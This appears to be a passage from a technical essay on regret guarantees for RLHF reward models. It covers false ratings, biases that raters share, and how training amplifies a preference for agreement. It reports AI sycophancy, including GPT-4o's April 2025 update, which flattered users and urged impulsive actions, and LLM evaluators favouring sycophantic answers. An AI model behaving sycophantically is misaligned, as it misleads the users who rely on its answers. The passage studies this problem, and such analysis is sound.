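The worst-case model is useful because nobody can specify the distribution of next year's prompts, and its regret bound holds without one. But it leaves out some probabilities that developers do know. They can draw stored prompts at random and compute how likely the policy was to write each answer. Such assumptions follow from how the system works, and they make thresholds easy to learn, which is impossible in the worst case.

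The adversarial model also covers adaptive policies. A guarantee that assumes independent data no longer applies once the policy starts to learn from the reward model, while a worst-case guarantee still does. But this argument only justifies treating the inputs as adversarial. Foster and Rakhlin's setting for SquareCB, in which an adversary picks the contexts and the ratings are honest but noisy, fits the evidence better than a model in which the adversary also sets the labels.

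The regret bound still holds when ratings are manipulated, but it then applies to regret measured on the manipulated ratings. Under absolute loss with scores in [0, 1], replacing one rating changes the difference between the learner's loss and a competitor's by at most 2. So if C of the ratings are false, the regret measured on the ratings that honest raters would have given for the same inputs is at most the usual bound plus 2C.

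If a linear last layer has a regret bound of 500 after a million ratings, and 1% of those ratings are false, the bound rises to 20,500, or about 0.02 per round. The increase is proportional to the number of false ratings, so the guarantee weakens gradually.

### Arguments against it

The most common complaint is that worst-case rates are too pessimistic. For two-layer networks, even the improved bound on R_T was 52 after a million rounds, although R_T cannot exceed 1. The adversarial assumption only partly explains this kind of result. Lipschitz reward functions of ten features have the same slow rates with independent data, and for linear functions an adversary makes learning almost no harder. An algorithm with a worst-case guarantee can also do much better on an easier stream.

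Critics can also point to simple classes that are unlearnable under this model. A learner of thresholds has regret of T/2 over T rounds against an adversary that bisects the interval. This adversary picks every input from the region where the learner is still uncertain. After 20 rounds, the learner knows the threshold to within a millionth and would judge almost any ordinary answer correctly, but its regret keeps growing.

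Even so, the infinite dimension is a useful warning. A policy rewarded for crossing a cutoff may write many answers very close to the cutoff, where errors matter. A developer who can choose the form of the score can avoid the problem by using a ramp instead of a hard cutoff.

A third objection is that the comparator is fixed. Suppose raters' mean score is 0.3 for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.7 for the next 5,000. Under squared loss, always predicting 0.5 gives no expected regret relative to the best constant, but each prediction is 0.2 away from the mean score, and these squared errors add up to 400. Adversarial labels already allow for drift, so the defect is in the benchmark, and dynamic regret corrects it.

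### Biases that raters share

These arguments all leave out the possibility that raters may err in the same direction, which is a problem for both independent and adversarial streams. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, and that RLHF strongly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. This does not prove a bias, because structured answers may be better. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

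On these controlled pairs, people preferred the sycophantic version only about half the time, while language models acting as evaluators chose it in about 75–85% of cases. A developer who replaces human raters with a model can introduce a bias that the humans did not have.

The result for human raters seems to conflict with the study of hypothetical conflicts, in which participants rated sycophantic answers higher. The difference may depend on who does the rating. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Participants in the conflict study judged advice to themselves, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged answers to opinions that a model had written. The studies also differ in other ways, so comparing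 them does not test the conjecture.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

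In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI states that the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback", namely thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Other changes in the update concerned memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that in combination they may have contributed to sycophancy. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which had likely amplified the shift.

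OpenAI presents the ratings as one probable contributor and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes. It does not mention manipulation. Honest ratings from users who like agreement would be enough to produce the effect it describes.

The account also shows why such a bias is hard to notice. Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that users liked the model. OpenAI's metrics for such trials include the same thumbs ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

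### Why low regret preserves a shared bias

Suppose each comparison pairs an answer that corrects a user's mistake with one that endorses it. By the developer's standard, the correction should win 60% of the time. But raters share a preference for agreement and choose the correction only 40% of the time. F contains an unbiased reward function that gives the correction a 0.6 probability of winning and a biased one that gives it 0.4.

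The biased function has the lower expected log loss on the raters' labels, by 0.2 · ln 1.5 = 0.081 nats per comparison. After 10,000 comparisons it is ahead by about 811 nats, so it is almost certainly the better function in hindsight. A learner that keeps the unbiased function has regret of about 811 nats, while one that uses the biased function from the start has none. A learner with a sufficiently strong regret guarantee must therefore adopt the bias.

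More data do not help, since Shapira and colleagues already analyse a reward fitted to the exact preference probabilities, as if the developer had unlimited labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting answers exactly when the average log odds of agreement beating correction are positive. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without meeting this condition, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

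Training a policy on the reward then amplifies the bias. Suppose the initial model endorses the mistake half the time, all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another. If β is again the strength of the penalty on departures from the initial model, the result is:

| Raters who choose agreement | Reward difference | Agreeing answers, β = 0.2 | Agreeing answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
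| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 88% | 98% |

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such reward differences are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers made agreement more frequent on those prompts as N grew, and less frequent on the others.

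The lower bound of Shi and colleagues implies that a constant shared bias can cause regret proportional to the number of rounds, when regret is measured against the ideal preferences. The biased labels also change the policy, which affects the data the system collects next.

A developer needs information from outside the ratings to remove a shared bias, and a blunt correction can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for reducing the influence of length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

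Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower correction, which they have not yet tested in training. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief, just large enough to keep the policy from agreeing more often than the initial model does. In the last row of the table, the penalty is 0.41, which equals the whole reward difference. Applying the penalty requires knowing whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it, and the ratings record neither.
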